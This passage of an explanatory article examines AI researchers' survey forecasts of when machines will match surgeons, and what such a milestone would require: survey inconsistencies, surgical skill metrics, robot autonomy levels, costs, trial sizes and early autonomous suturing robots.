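Adamczewski also objects to how the published charts show disagreement. Grace and colleagues draw a narrow 95% band around the average curve to show how precisely they measured the average, which is fairly precisely, given hundreds of respondents. A band containing 95% of researchers' answers would cover almost the whole chart, but a casual reader could easily mistake the narrow band for that one. Adamczewski instead shades the middle half of respondents. For the combined question, a quarter of all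 respondents gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%.

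## What dates did experts give for surgery, and how did they change?

After 2016, AI researchers moved their predicted date for surgery later, then moved it part of the way back. Grace and colleagues found that researchers gave earlier dates in 2023 than in 2022 for all four occupations in the survey. The 2023 dates for the surgeon, truck driver and retail salesperson were still later than those given in 2016, and only the date for the AI researcher was earlier.

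Grace and colleagues describe how the forecasts for these jobs changed between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, but the main text of their paper doesn't give a year for each job, so some entries in this table are limits instead of exact years. For December 2024, Portfolio gives only the two general dates.

| Year in which the aggregate forecast reaches 50% | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
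| Truck driver | 2027 | after 2027 | after 2027, but earlier than in the 2022 round | – |
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | after 2031 | after 2031, but earlier than in the 2022 round | – |
| Surgeon | 2053 | after 2053 | after 2053, but earlier than in the 2022 round | – |
| AI researcher | 2096 to 2140, depending on region | earlier than in 2016 | earlier than in the 2022 round | – |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
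| Full automation of labor (FAOL) | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |

The published figures differ slightly in two places. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 survey's forecast for HLMI as 37 years away, or 2059. The 2017 paper gives the forecast for FAOL as 120 years away in its abstract and 122 in its text.

Two forecasts in the 2023 column are inconsistent. Researchers expected machines to have an even chance of doing every task by 2047, but not of doing a surgeon's job until after 2053.

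### Later after 2016, earlier after 2022

Researchers' date for surgery was 2053 in the 2016 survey and had moved later by 2022. If their views had not changed, the date would have stayed at 2053 and the wait would have shrunk from 37 years to 31. Of the 18 narrow tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with the 2016 round, 15 had moved later and three earlier. The date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060.

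The three jobs whose dates moved later all involve handling things or dealing with customers in person, and the one that moved earlier is done at a computer. Researchers may have become more doubtful about robots and more hopeful about software, but four jobs are too few to establish that, and many of the tasks whose dates moved later need no robot.

Most of the dates moved earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. During that time, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and governments began to discuss regulating AI. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 48 years earlier. Of the 32 narrow tasks in both rounds, 21 had earlier dates and 11 had later ones, and the average shift was only one year.

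Grace and colleagues tested the change for surgery among respondents who gave years instead of probabilities. They compared trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme answers at each end, so that a few answers of "never" would not distort the result. The trimmed mean for surgery was 5.9 years earlier in 2023, with an interval from 0.3 to 11.6 years and a p-value of 0.04. If researchers' views had not changed, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in sampling about 4% of the time.

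That is fairly weak evidence that the surgeon date moved, and the true shift could be anywhere from a few months to more than a decade. The same test gave p-values of 0.0001 for HLMI and 0.0052 for FAOL, so we can be much surer that those dates moved. The surgeon result is more believable because the dates for the other three jobs moved in the same direction. But the surgeon date moved less than the general dates did, and it comes below HLMI in Grace and colleagues' ranking of milestones by how far their dates fell.

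The wider range of conferences in 2023 doesn't seem to explain the shift either. The 58% of respondents who had published at one of the original two conferences gave answers very similar to those of the full sample.

The December 2024 answers moved the forecast date for HLMI another five years earlier and the date for FAOL another 18 years earlier. According to Portfolio, these answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026. They therefore do not reflect how researchers reacted to the systems released in 2025 and 2026.

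### Regional differences in 2016

In their 2017 paper, Grace and colleagues also calculated separate dates by where respondents studied as undergraduates. The numbers are years from 2016 until the forecast reaches 50%.

| | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13.2 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| Retail salesperson | 18.8 | 20.2 | 10.0 |
| Surgeon | 46.4 | 41.0 | 31.4 |
| AI researcher | 80.0 | 123.6 | 109.0 |
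| Full automation of labor | 130.8 | 168.6 | 104.2 |

For surgery, these waits correspond to about 2062 for people who studied in Europe, 2057 for North America and 2047 for Asia. This 15-year spread is wide for a forecast usually given as a single date, but much narrower than the spread for HLMI, which respondents from Asia expected in 30 years and those from North America in 74.

The two groups' dates differed by 44 years for machines that can do every task, by less than ten years for surgeons, and by less than five months for truck drivers. People seem to agree more when they are picturing the same job, especially one that companies are already trying to automate. A question about "every task" leaves more room for a respondent's general outlook on AI to affect the answer.

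Respondents from Europe gave the latest dates for surgeons but the earliest for AI researchers, so no region was more optimistic about everything. Small differences in the table may be noise, because only some of the 352 respondents received the occupation questions, and dividing them by region makes the groups even smaller. The difference between Asia and North America is better established for HLMI because Grace and colleagues found it again in 2022 and 2023, but they don't show what causes it. Where someone studied only roughly indicates where they come from, and many of the respondents from Asia now study or work elsewhere.

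### A surgeon later than every task

Suppose that a surgeon's job consists of tasks. Then machines that can do every task can do a surgeon's job, and the job might well fall to them sooner. For any year *t*, a consistent forecaster must therefore accept

$$P(\text{every task by } t) \le P(\text{surgeon's job by } t)$$

If every respondent follows this rule, the average of their curves does too, so the average curve for surgery must reach 50% no later than the one for HLMI. It did in 2016, when the dates were 2053 for surgery and 2061 for HLMI. By 2023 the order had reversed, because the HLMI date had moved 14 years earlier, to 2047, and the surgery date had moved later.

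If "every task" is taken literally, a surgeon's tasks include coordinating the operation and looking after the patient from the first appointment to the last. These responsibilities are therefore not a reason to think an occupation is more than its tasks.

The survey software randomly gave the two questions to different people, so the conflicting answers don't mean that any one person contradicted themselves. If the same people had answered both, some would presumably have noticed the conflict and changed an answer.

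This explains how the contradiction could survive, but not what caused it. Respondents were assigned to the two groups at random, so the groups should have held similar opinions. Chance could produce a small difference between them, and it may have contributed to the contradiction for surgery. But surgery is not the only job that was given an impossible date. Already in 2016, respondents from North America put the AI researcher's job 50 years after HLMI, and those from Asia put it 79 years after. Respondents from Asia also put surgery slightly after HLMI that year, expecting HLMI in 30 years and robot surgeons in 31.4.

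The widest gap of this kind is between high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). Comparing how many years people expected to wait gives a different impression from comparing the dates they gave.

| Survey | Years until HLMI | Years until FAOL | Difference in years | FAOL wait as a multiple of HLMI wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 45 | 120 | 75 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 38 | 142 | 104 | 3.7 |
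| 2023 | 24 | 93 | 69 | 3.9 |
| December 2024 | 18 | 74 | 56 | 4.1 |

The gap between the two groups' forecasts has nearly halved in years since 2022, but the ratio of the longer wait to the shorter has risen slightly in every round. If respondents were gradually coming to see the two questions as equivalent, that ratio should be falling. Both groups shortened their waits by about a third between 2022 and 2023, and by a fifth to a quarter between 2023 and 2024. They seem to have reacted to the same news in much the same way, but from very different starting points.

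### Possible explanations

The explanations that Grace and colleagues suggest for the gap between HLMI and FAOL don't all fit the surgeon's date equally well.

Because only the HLMI question ruled out major disruption to science, someone who dated the surgeon's job could allow for a war or a ban on AI research and so give a later year. This may account for much of the discrepancy over surgeons if that discrepancy is only several years. It would have to be an enormous effect to explain FAOL. In Adamczewski's rerun of the 2023 data, the forecast for FAOL reaches 20% in 2051, when the forecast for HLMI is already a little over 50%. If *d* is the chance that some disaster prevents full automation by then, and nothing else separates the two questions, then

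$$0.5 \times (1 - d) = 0.2, \qquad d = 0.6$$

The average respondent would have to expect at least a 60% chance of such a disaster by 2051. It is hard to believe that the average AI researcher does, though a few may.

The order of the questions may have made full automation seem far off, but it does little to explain the date respondents gave for surgeons, because they gave it before they had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated.

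If respondents think of physical work only when a question is about occupations, this should matter most for surgery. Researchers do seem to recognise hard physical work when they are asked about a specific physical task. The 2023 round included installing the wiring in a house, which Grace and colleagues chart among the late milestones, with surgery and unsolved problems in mathematics. HLMI also includes house wiring, but nothing in the HLMI question brings it to mind.

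Two pieces of evidence count against this as the main explanation. An AI researcher's job involves hardly any physical work, yet in 2016 its date was much further out of line than the surgeon's. And in Walsh's survey, robotics experts, who are unlikely to forget about physical work, gave a median date for HLMI only four years later than the AI experts' median.

A broader version of the idea fits better. Naming any difficult job may bring its difficulties to mind, physical or not. A respondent who reads "Surgeon" can imagine a bleeding artery or a tumour that isn't where the scan showed it, and one who reads "AI researcher" can recall what went wrong with their last project. "Every task" includes all these problems but doesn't bring them to mind. Psychologists have found the same kind of mistake in many other judgments. One example is the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate a combination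 of things as more likely than one of its parts.

The regional figures from 2016 weakly support this. Respondents from Asia put the automation of the AI researcher's job later (109.0 years away) than the automation of all jobs (104.2 years away). Both questions were in the occupation set, with the same definition of automation and no assumption about science, so neither of the wording differences between HLMI and FAOL can explain the gap. But the gap is less than five years and comes from one small group, and respondents from the other two regions put the two dates in the right order.

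People may also have read "fully automatable" as a prediction about the job market. Although they were told to ignore adoption, they might have given surgeons a later date to allow time for licensing and for hospitals to buy the machines. But AI research has no licensing body, and the people who would adopt an automated researcher are the ones building it, so adoption delays can't explain why AI research got the latest date of the four jobs.

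Averaging is a less likely culprit, since the separate 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL hardly changed when Adamczewski used the median instead.

Naming the job probably has the largest effect on the surgeon's date, and the missing assumption about science probably adds some years. AI Impacts could test this by asking the same people about both surgeons and HLMI, in random order. If most of them gave surgeons the earlier date, the contradiction would come from asking separate groups. If many still gave HLMI the earlier date, they must mean something narrower by "every task" than the definition says.

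### Which date is more believable?

The two dates contradict each other, so on reflection researchers would have to move HLMI later than 2047, move surgery earlier than the date they gave in 2023, or both.

The survey's third method, which extrapolates from progress in each respondent's own area of AI, offers some support for the earlier dates. In 2023 it gave a median of 19 more years until human-level performance in that area, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. The calculation ignores acceleration, although 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field. Accounting for that acceleration would shorten the estimate.

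But human-level performance in one area is much easier to reach than HLMI. Speech recognition could reach it without bringing anyone closer to a machine that can remove a gallbladder. The median also describes the middle area, while a robot surgeon depends on several areas and won't be possible until the slowest of them is ready. So the projection is better evidence about transcription or translation than about surgery.

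The gap between 2047 and a date somewhere after 2053 may also be small by the standards of these surveys, since asking for probabilities instead of years moved the 2023 survey's date for HLMI by 17 years. Because question format can change the dates that much, the results can't establish that researchers expect AI to take longer to match surgeons than to match other workers.

Comparisons within the occupation questions are safer, because the same people answered them in the same format. In all three regions in 2016, the date for surgeons was well after the dates for truck drivers and retail salespeople, and well before the date for AI researchers. That order doesn't depend on how respondents understood "every task".

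### Forecasts from outside the series

Grace and colleagues compare their results with several other forecasts, but these are about AI in general, not surgery or any other single job. In 2023, the median forecast on the forecasting website Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in 2039. By 2025, that date had moved to 2031. Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, gave 2043. Among researchers who study AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra gave 2040 and Holden Karnofsky gave 2060.

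Forecasts from explicit models vary much more. One compares the computing power needed to train AI with estimates drawn from biology, and gives 2052. Another estimates when someone could simulate a whole human brain, and gives 2064. Others give dates after 2100, and one gives a date after 3000.

None of these forecasts can substitute directly for one about surgeons. Some are about artificial general intelligence, and others are about "transformative" AI, meaning AI that hugely changes the economy. As Grace and colleagues point out, AI could transform the economy without being general. Software that did most office work would qualify, but it might not be able to perform surgery.

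The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives more specific forecasts. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and compares their forecasts with those of the public and of superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. In spring 2026 it asked when an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037.

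Long operations can also take eight hours, but a programmer can run the code, find the mistake and try again, while a surgeon who cuts the wrong duct can't undo it. An 80% success rate that would be useful in software would be intolerable in an operating theatre. The forecast may still matter for surgery indirectly, because better software could help engineers design and train surgical robots, but the panel's answers don't establish how much it would help.

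Experts on such panels also disagree widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts put an 81% chance on AI solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of unsolved problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter put the chance at only 30%. Experts would probably disagree at least as much about surgery, because the standard for matching a surgeon is less clear than the standard for solving a mathematics problem, and because surgery also depends on robots.

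The public generally expects slower progress than the experts do. Portfolio reports this pattern in 71% of the panel's forecasts. For example, experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10%.

The heads of the leading AI companies expect much more progress than the panel's median expert does. They have an interest in forecasting rapid progress, because it helps them raise money and recruit staff. But they also know about systems that outsiders haven't seen, which is a good reason to listen to them about software and a weaker one for surgery, unless their companies are testing robots on living tissue.

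## What would count as matching a surgeon?

The survey's definition covers a surgeon's whole job, from deciding whether to operate to looking after the patient until recovery, so a machine could operate better than anyone and still not meet it.

### The parts of the job

Deciding whether to operate may matter most, since a flawless operation on someone who didn't need it does only harm. Suppose doctors refer 1,000 patients, of whom 400 would benefit from surgery. A surgeon operates on only those 400, and 16 of them (4%) have complications. A machine operates on all 1,000, and 20 of them (2%) have complications. The machine has performed 600 needless operations, yet it would appear twice as safe as the surgeon in a study of complications per operation.

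*Balancing Objectivity and Humanity*, a paper on the ethics of surgical decisions, discusses how surgeons disagree about whom to operate on. In one study it cites, most surgeons said they considered their comfort with the procedure and the resources they had, and were willing to refer patients to someone with better results. The right decision therefore depends partly on who would operate, and a machine would need to assess its own limits as accurately as surgeons assess theirs.

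Planning an operation means choosing a route to the diseased tissue, deciding what to spare on the way, and preparing a fallback. Some machines already do part of this from scans. Handling the unexpected is harder because any particular emergency is rare, so engineers have few examples to train a machine on, and a trial may end before one occurs.

There is some evidence that leading the team affects patients. AHRQ PSNet's *Safety culture and complications after bariatric surgery*, a summary on a US government patient-safety site, describes a study of weight-loss surgery in 22 Michigan hospitals. Complication rates tended to be highest where nurses thought teamwork and coordination were poor. *Enhancing Surgical Safety and Efficiency*, a review of recording systems in operating theatres, cites a study that linked bad non-technical behaviour to errors. Neither finding proves that poor teamwork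 causes harm, because a run of difficult operations could also strain a team. But a machine in charge of an operation would at least have to warn the anaesthetist before clamping a large vessel, and respond when the anaesthetist reports falling blood pressure.

Care after an operation depends on what happened during it. A surgeon who was unhappy with a join in the bowel will watch that patient more closely for a leak. If one machine operates and another system monitors the ward, the monitoring system needs a record of which parts of the operation may not have gone well.

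### "Better" at what?

Someone could judge a surgeon by patients' deaths, complications, how well their bodies work afterwards, or how skilful the operating looks. Surgeons who do best on one measure don't always do best on the others.

*Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues, 2013) studied 20 weight-loss surgeons in Michigan. Each submitted one video of a gastric bypass, and at least ten other surgeons rated it from 1 to 5 without knowing whose it was. The researchers compared the ratings with outcomes from a registry of 10,343 patients. The first five rows below show the main results, as reproduced by The Incidental Economist, a health-policy blog. The other rows come from *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery*, which compares patients one year after the same operation.

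| Outcome | Highest-rated quarter of surgeons | Lowest-rated quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Complications | 5.2% | 14.5% |
| Deaths | 0.05% | 0.26% |
| Further operation | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| Readmission to hospital | 2.7% | 6.3% |
| Length of operation | 98 minutes | 137 minutes |
| Excess weight lost after one year | 67.2% | 68.5% |
| Diabetes resolved after one year | 72.8% | 78.8% |

The lowest-rated surgeons had nearly three times the complication rate and five times the death rate of the highest-rated. But their patients lost just as much weight, which was the purpose of the operation, and more of those patients were free of diabetes. The diabetes result may be due to chance or to differences between the patients. A machine with the safety record of the highest-rated surgeons would be a great improvement on the lowest-rated, even though its patients would lose no more weight.

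The goals of an operation can conflict. When surgeons remove a cancerous prostate, they try to spare the nerves beside it that control erections. Cutting further from the prostate makes them more likely to remove all the cancer, but also more likely to damage the nerves. Patients differ in how much of one risk they would accept to reduce the other, so two machines could each be better than surgeons for different patients.

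### Why a skill score isn't a patient outcome

Skill ratings are attractive because they are available the same day, while it may take a year to find out whether a patient has recovered. The best-known method is the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills (OSATS), which dates from the 1990s. An examiner watches an operation and gives one to five points on each of seven items, for a maximum of 35. *Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of training in keyhole surgery, lists the items as respect for tissue, time and motion, instrument handling, knowledge of instruments, flow of the operation, use of assistants and knowledge of the procedure. *Entry-Level Forward Surgical Team Training in 5th Grade Students*, which describes a course for military medical students, gives the wording for each score. For respect for tissue, one point means the trainee often used unnecessary force or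 caused damage, and five means the trainee consistently handled tissue appropriately, with minimal damage.

Davis's warning about vocational exams applies to this scale too. A person who works smoothly probably knows what comes next and could cope with a small surprise, but a robot could repeat a smooth sequence of movements without either ability.

Researchers have seldom checked surgical skill scores against patient outcomes, even for human surgeons. *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures* (Grüter, Van Lieshout and colleagues, 2023) covers 55 studies of 41 scoring tools. Only 12 compared scores with patient outcomes, although 11 of those found that better scores went with better outcomes. Many more checked only whether experienced surgeons scored higher than beginners. Three studies tested AI tools, but none of them used patient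 outcomes.

AHRQ PSNet's *Association between surgeon technical skills and patient outcomes* (2020) summarises a study in which differences in skill accounted for more than 25% of the variation in outcomes. *Surgical Technical Skill and Long-Term Survival After Surgery for Colon Cancer* (Stenger, 2020) reports that patients of higher-rated surgeons also lived longer. But *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy* (Varban, Thumma and colleagues, 2019) found no correlation between skill ratings and overall complications among 25 surgeons performing a simpler weight-loss operation, in which part of the stomach is removed. The higher-rated surgeons did have fewer cases of bleeding and obstruction. Skill may matter less when the operation is easier, or overall complications may be too broad a measure to show its effect.

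Researchers at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles, have tried to connect the surgeon's movements directly to the outcome. *End to End AI System for Surgical Gesture Sequence Recognition* (Li, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2025) describes Frame-to-Outcome, a system that analyses video of the nerve-sparing part of a robot-assisted prostate operation. The Greek news site Newsbeast reports that the study appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*.

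The system first labels each frame of the video with one of ten gestures, such as peeling, spreading, clipping or cutting with heat. A ten-minute video contains about 270 gestures, each about two seconds long. The software then turns the frame labels into a sequence and calculates how often each gesture occurs, how long it lasts and what follows it. A second model uses these figures to predict whether the patient will have recovered erectile function a year later. Li and colleagues used 294 videos of 23 surgeons for the gestures, but they had outcomes for only 138 patients.

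The final predictions were right 79% of the time when the system labelled the gestures, compared with 75% when trained people did. Cedars-Sinai's *AI System Reads Surgical Videos to Predict Patient Recovery* describes this as the system matching "annotations by human experts". That is fair, but the experts here are people who label videos. The system did not operate on anyone, and ICT&health's *AI beoordeelt operatietechniek bij prostaatkanker* (a Dutch press report) says the researchers intend it as an aid for surgeons.

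The 79% is also less impressive than it sounds. *AI model predicts patient outcomes from surgical gestures* (Heard, Deo and colleagues, 2026), a closely related study by the same group, found that only 35% of 147 patients had recovered erectile function after a year. Predicting failure for every patient would therefore have been right 65% of the time. If the share was similar among the 138 patients, the system did 14 points better than that, and the 95% confidence interval around the 79%, from 67% to 91%, barely excludes 65%.

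Li and colleagues also tested 2,484 features of the gesture sequences for a link to recovery. If none were linked, about 124 would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. Half of the 50 strongest features were the same whether people or the software had labelled the gestures. This is good evidence that the software labels gestures much as people do, but weaker evidence that those features affect recovery, because both analyses used the same patients and a coincidence in that group would show up in both.

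Patients did better when the surgeon took longer and moved the camera more, which conflicts with the usual idea of skill. OSATS, for example, gives points for economy of motion. Slow work may protect the nerves, or surgeons may be able to take their time only when the anatomy is straightforward. Heard and colleagues say they are far from showing causes. Until the cause is known, training a robot to maximise a score based on these measures would be risky, because it might learn to peel tissue slowly without sparing any more nerves.

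### Better than which surgeons?

A robot with a complication rate of 8% would have been much safer than the lowest-rated quarter of Birkmeyer's surgeons and clearly less safe than the highest-rated quarter. Whether a robot has reached the milestone can therefore depend on which surgeons it is compared with, at least for gastric bypass. *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014), a letter in the journal that published the study, warned that the result may not hold for other types of surgery.

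Taking the average surgeon as the standard leaves another choice, because some surgeons operate much more than others. In Varban and colleagues' study, surgeons in the highest-rated quarter did about 224 of the stomach operations a year each, and those in the lowest-rated quarter did about 73. The share of patients who needed a further operation was 0.24% for the first group and 0.92% for the second. Counting only these two groups, and giving each surgeon equal weight, the average is

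$$\frac{0.24 + 0.92}{2} = 0.58\%$$

But if each operation has equal weight, it is

$$\frac{224 \times 0.24 + 73 \times 0.92}{224 + 73} \approx 0.41\%$$

A machine with a rate of 0.5% would do better than the average surgeon but worse than the average operation. The comparison with the average operation matters more to patients, because busy surgeons operate on most of them.

Busy surgeons also have better results in some other fields. *Hospital and surgeon volume versus outcomes after colorectal cancer surgery*, a review of earlier analyses, found that the odds of dying after bowel-cancer surgery were about 30% lower with high-volume surgeons. Heard and colleagues found no connection between how many operations of the same kind a surgeon had done and patients' recovery of erectile function, but the median surgeon in their study had already done 2,000, so it provides little evidence about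 beginners.

Beating the *best* surgeon would be a much harder standard for the machine to meet, and someone would first have to identify that surgeon. A surgeon with a true complication rate of 5% and 200 patients will, by chance alone, usually have between 4 and 16 patients with complications, an observed rate of 2% to 8%. Choosing the surgeon with the lowest observed rate therefore partly selects for luck. A group of very good surgeons would be a more reliable standard than any one of them.

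### How much help is "unaided"?

Engineers grade surgical robots by how much they do without a surgeon's control. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* sets out a 0-to-5 scale adapted from one for self-driving vehicles. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, applied levels 1 to 5 to robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. They screened almost 38,000 records and found 49 robots. The descriptions of levels 4 and 5 are based on *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*.

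| Level of surgical autonomy | What the robot does | Cleared robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Nothing on its own | Not counted |
| 1: robot assistance | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
| 2: task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for a particular task | 4 |
| 3: conditional autonomy | Makes a plan for the individual patient and carries it out under supervision | 3 |
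| 4: high autonomy | Performs a complete procedure with minimal human intervention | 0 |
| 5: full autonomy | Operates with no human involvement | 0 |

The three robots at level 3 mill bone for joint replacements, take prostate biopsies and extract hair follicles for transplant. A robot's level depends a good deal on who is grading it. *Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 article on operating-room technology, puts robotic bone milling at level 4, together with laser eye surgery, because the machine removes the tissue itself once the surgeon has approved the plan. The FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" since 2015 because, in its view, none of the robots it has cleared has any autonomy.

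The survey's "unaided" machine would have to be at level 5, or level 4 if the remaining help came from nurses and anaesthetists. The scale measures how much control the robot has, not how good its results are, so a level 5 robot could still be a terrible surgeon. The scale also applies to one procedure at a time. A laser that reshapes a cornea by itself can't remove an appendix, and the surgeon still has to decide whether the patient should have laser treatment.

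Supervision makes a surgical robot's own results hard to measure. Suppose a robot performs 1,000 operations, a surgeon takes over in 30 of them, and all the patients do well. Those results come from the robot and the surgeon together. Some of the 30 patients might have died without the surgeon, but the robot might have completed other operations safely if the surgeon had waited. Counting every takeover as a failure could therefore understate the robot's ability, while counting none would credit it with the surgeon's work.

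This situation may last a long time. In *AI-embodied surgical robots can revolutionize surgery*, a press release for a paper by surgeons and researchers at King's College London, Prokar Dasgupta says human surgeons must remain "the chief decision-makers". He and his colleagues expect surgeons to move towards supervising and coordinating as robots become more autonomous. If hospitals follow that advice, they will collect a lot of evidence about supervised robots and very little about unaided ones.

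### Which costs count towards "more cheaply"?

The obvious comparison is between the surgeon's pay and the price of using the machine. But an operation also takes up a theatre and its staff, and complications are expensive to treat. A simple estimate of the cost of one operation is

$$C = F + mt + qK$$

where *F* is the charge for the surgeon or machine, *m* is the cost of a minute in theatre, *t* is the length of the operation in minutes, *q* is the chance of a complication and *K* is the average cost of treating one.

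If we assume invented prices of $1,500 for the surgeon, $30 a minute for the theatre and $20,000 for a complication, Birkmeyer's figures for time and complications imply that an operation costs $5,480 with a surgeon in the highest-rated quarter and $8,510 with one in the lowest. If a machine cost $500 per operation and had the same complication rate as the highest-rated quarter, but took three hours, the operation would cost $6,940. That is less than with the lowest-rated surgeon but more than with the highest-rated one.

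If a surgeon has to stand by during the operation, the hospital pays for both the surgeon and the machine, so a machine that isn't autonomous is unlikely to be cheaper than a surgeon alone unless it is much faster or safer. Approval also costs money. Regulators have treated the cleared robots as moderate-risk devices, but Lee and colleagues note speculation that level 4 and 5 robots would count as high-risk, which often makes approval much slower and more expensive. It isn't clear whether a forecaster should include the cost of approval, since the survey question sets approval aside.

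### How many operations would it take to tell?

Researchers usually begin by asking whether a new method is not much worse than the old one. A non-inferiority trial tests whether the new method is worse by more than a margin that the researchers state in advance. If patients go at random to a machine or a surgeon, in groups of equal size, the number needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

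Here *p* is the true complication rate, which the formula assumes is the same for the machine and the surgeon, and *d* is the margin. The 1.96 gives a machine that is worse by the full margin at most a 2.5% chance of passing, and the 0.84 gives an equally good machine an 80% chance.

With a complication rate of 5% and a margin of 2 percentage points,

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times 2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}860$$

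so the trial needs about 3,700 patients in all. This is a large surgical trial, but a feasible one.

Serious injuries are much rarer, and the margin has to shrink with them. A 2-point margin would be absurd for an injury that happens in 0.3% of operations, because a machine that caused nearly eight times as many could pass. With a margin of 0.1 points, which still allows a third more injuries,

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times 2 \times 0.003 \times 0.997}{0.001^2} \approx 47{,}000$$

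A robot that did five operations a day, 250 days a year, would need almost 38 years to treat its half of the patients. A hundred robots could do it in a few months, but a regulator would have to allow that many to be deployed before anyone knew whether they were safe.

A short run without any injuries proves little. A machine with a true injury rate of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 operations without injuring a patient.

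These figures are probably too low, because the formula assumes that patients are independent and that nobody drops out. Patients of the same surgeon tend to have similar results, so 1,860 patients treated by ten surgeons give less information about surgeons in general than the same number treated by a hundred. Copies of one machine share its software and its faults, which makes their results more uniform, but a fault that appears only with unusual anatomy could affect every copy without showing up in the trial.

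Passing would also not satisfy the survey's definition, which requires the machine to be better. If the machine reduced complications from 5% to 4%, a trial would need about 6,700 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Differences in deaths are even harder to detect. At the rates in Birkmeyer's study, distinguishing the highest-rated quarter of surgeons from the lowest would take about 160 patients per group using complications, but about 5,500 using deaths.

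All these numbers are for a single operation. Surgeons do many kinds, and results from one may not carry over even to a similar one. In *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery*, surgeons with the highest ratings for gastric bypass had a 5.7% complication rate in the simpler stomach operation, compared with 5.5% for those with the lowest ratings. Researchers would need separate evidence for many operations, or a good reason to think success in one predicts success in the others.

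### Easy and difficult patients

Without random assignment, the machine and the surgeons may treat different kinds of patients. This is called case selection, and it can reverse the result. Suppose surgeons have a complication rate of 2% with easy patients and 10% with difficult ones, and a machine has 3% and 12%. The machine is worse with both. But if hospitals cautiously give it 90% easy patients, while surgeons see equal numbers of each, the overall rates are

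$$\text{machine: } 0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 12 = 3.9\%$$

$$\text{surgeons: } 0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 10 = 6\%$$

and the machine looks much safer. The first robots to operate alone will almost certainly get the easy patients, so their early results are likely to be flattering.

Risk adjustment is meant to correct for this by estimating what the results would have been with similar patients. In this example, the machine's complication rate would rise to 7.5% with the surgeons' mix of patients, worse than the surgeons' 6%. The correction works only if the records show which patients were difficult.

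Wang, Wilder and colleagues (2024) met this problem in *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy*, a study of ten surgeons who remove kidney tumours. They adjusted for age, other illnesses, tumour size and a score for how difficult the tumour is to remove. Higher-rated surgeons left cancer at the edge of the removed tissue less often, and their patients went home sooner. But for each extra point of rated skill, the share of operations in which the surgeon cut off the kidney's blood supply for more than 30 minutes, which can harm the kidney, rose by 9.4 percentage points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the best surgeons' peers send them the hardest cases. If so, the adjustment didn't fully capture how hard those cases were, perhaps because the difficulty score was missing for 181 of the 569 patients.

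Random assignment avoids the problem for the patients in the trial. But researchers often leave out the frailest patients and the emergencies, and a surgeon on call has to treat those too.

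## How close have machines come to doing a surgeon's work?

The research robots that come closest to a surgeon's work have each done one part of one operation, on plastic models, on organs taken from pigs, or on a few living pigs. Other machines already remove tissue from patients without anyone steering them, but their work is much simpler.

### Sewing bowel in 2016

After removing a diseased stretch of bowel, a surgeon sews the two open ends together. This join, called an anastomosis, must be watertight because bowel contents that leak into the abdomen can kill the patient. The task suits a robot better than most surgery because the stitches are repetitive and the result is easy to test by pumping in fluid until it leaks.

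*Supervised autonomous robotic soft tissue surgery* (Shademan, Decker and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that sewed sections of bowel together while a surgeon supervised. The paper came out in May 2016, while AI Impacts was running the first ESPAI round. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) used a camera to record depth and detect fluorescent markers on the tissue, a program to plan the stitches, and a robot arm to place them. The team tested it on removed pig tissue and in living pigs, and compared it with expert surgeons who used either hand-held keyhole instruments or a robot they controlled. They measured how even the stitches were, the pressure at which the join leaked, how often the needle had to come out again, the time taken, and how much the join narrowed the bowel. Overall, they judged STAR's results superior.

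STAR had some advantages in this comparison. It did open surgery, with the bowel held still outside the body, which is easier than sewing through a keyhole incision. An operator also watched every step, and the group later reported that only 57.8% of the stitches had needed no adjustment. The robot and the surgeons did not differ significantly in needle mistakes, according to Medical Xpress' *Scientists program robot for 'soft tissue' surgery* (2016). Simon Leonard, one of the developers, called the machine they were designing "the equivalent of a fancy sewing machine", which seems accurate.

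### The same job through a keyhole

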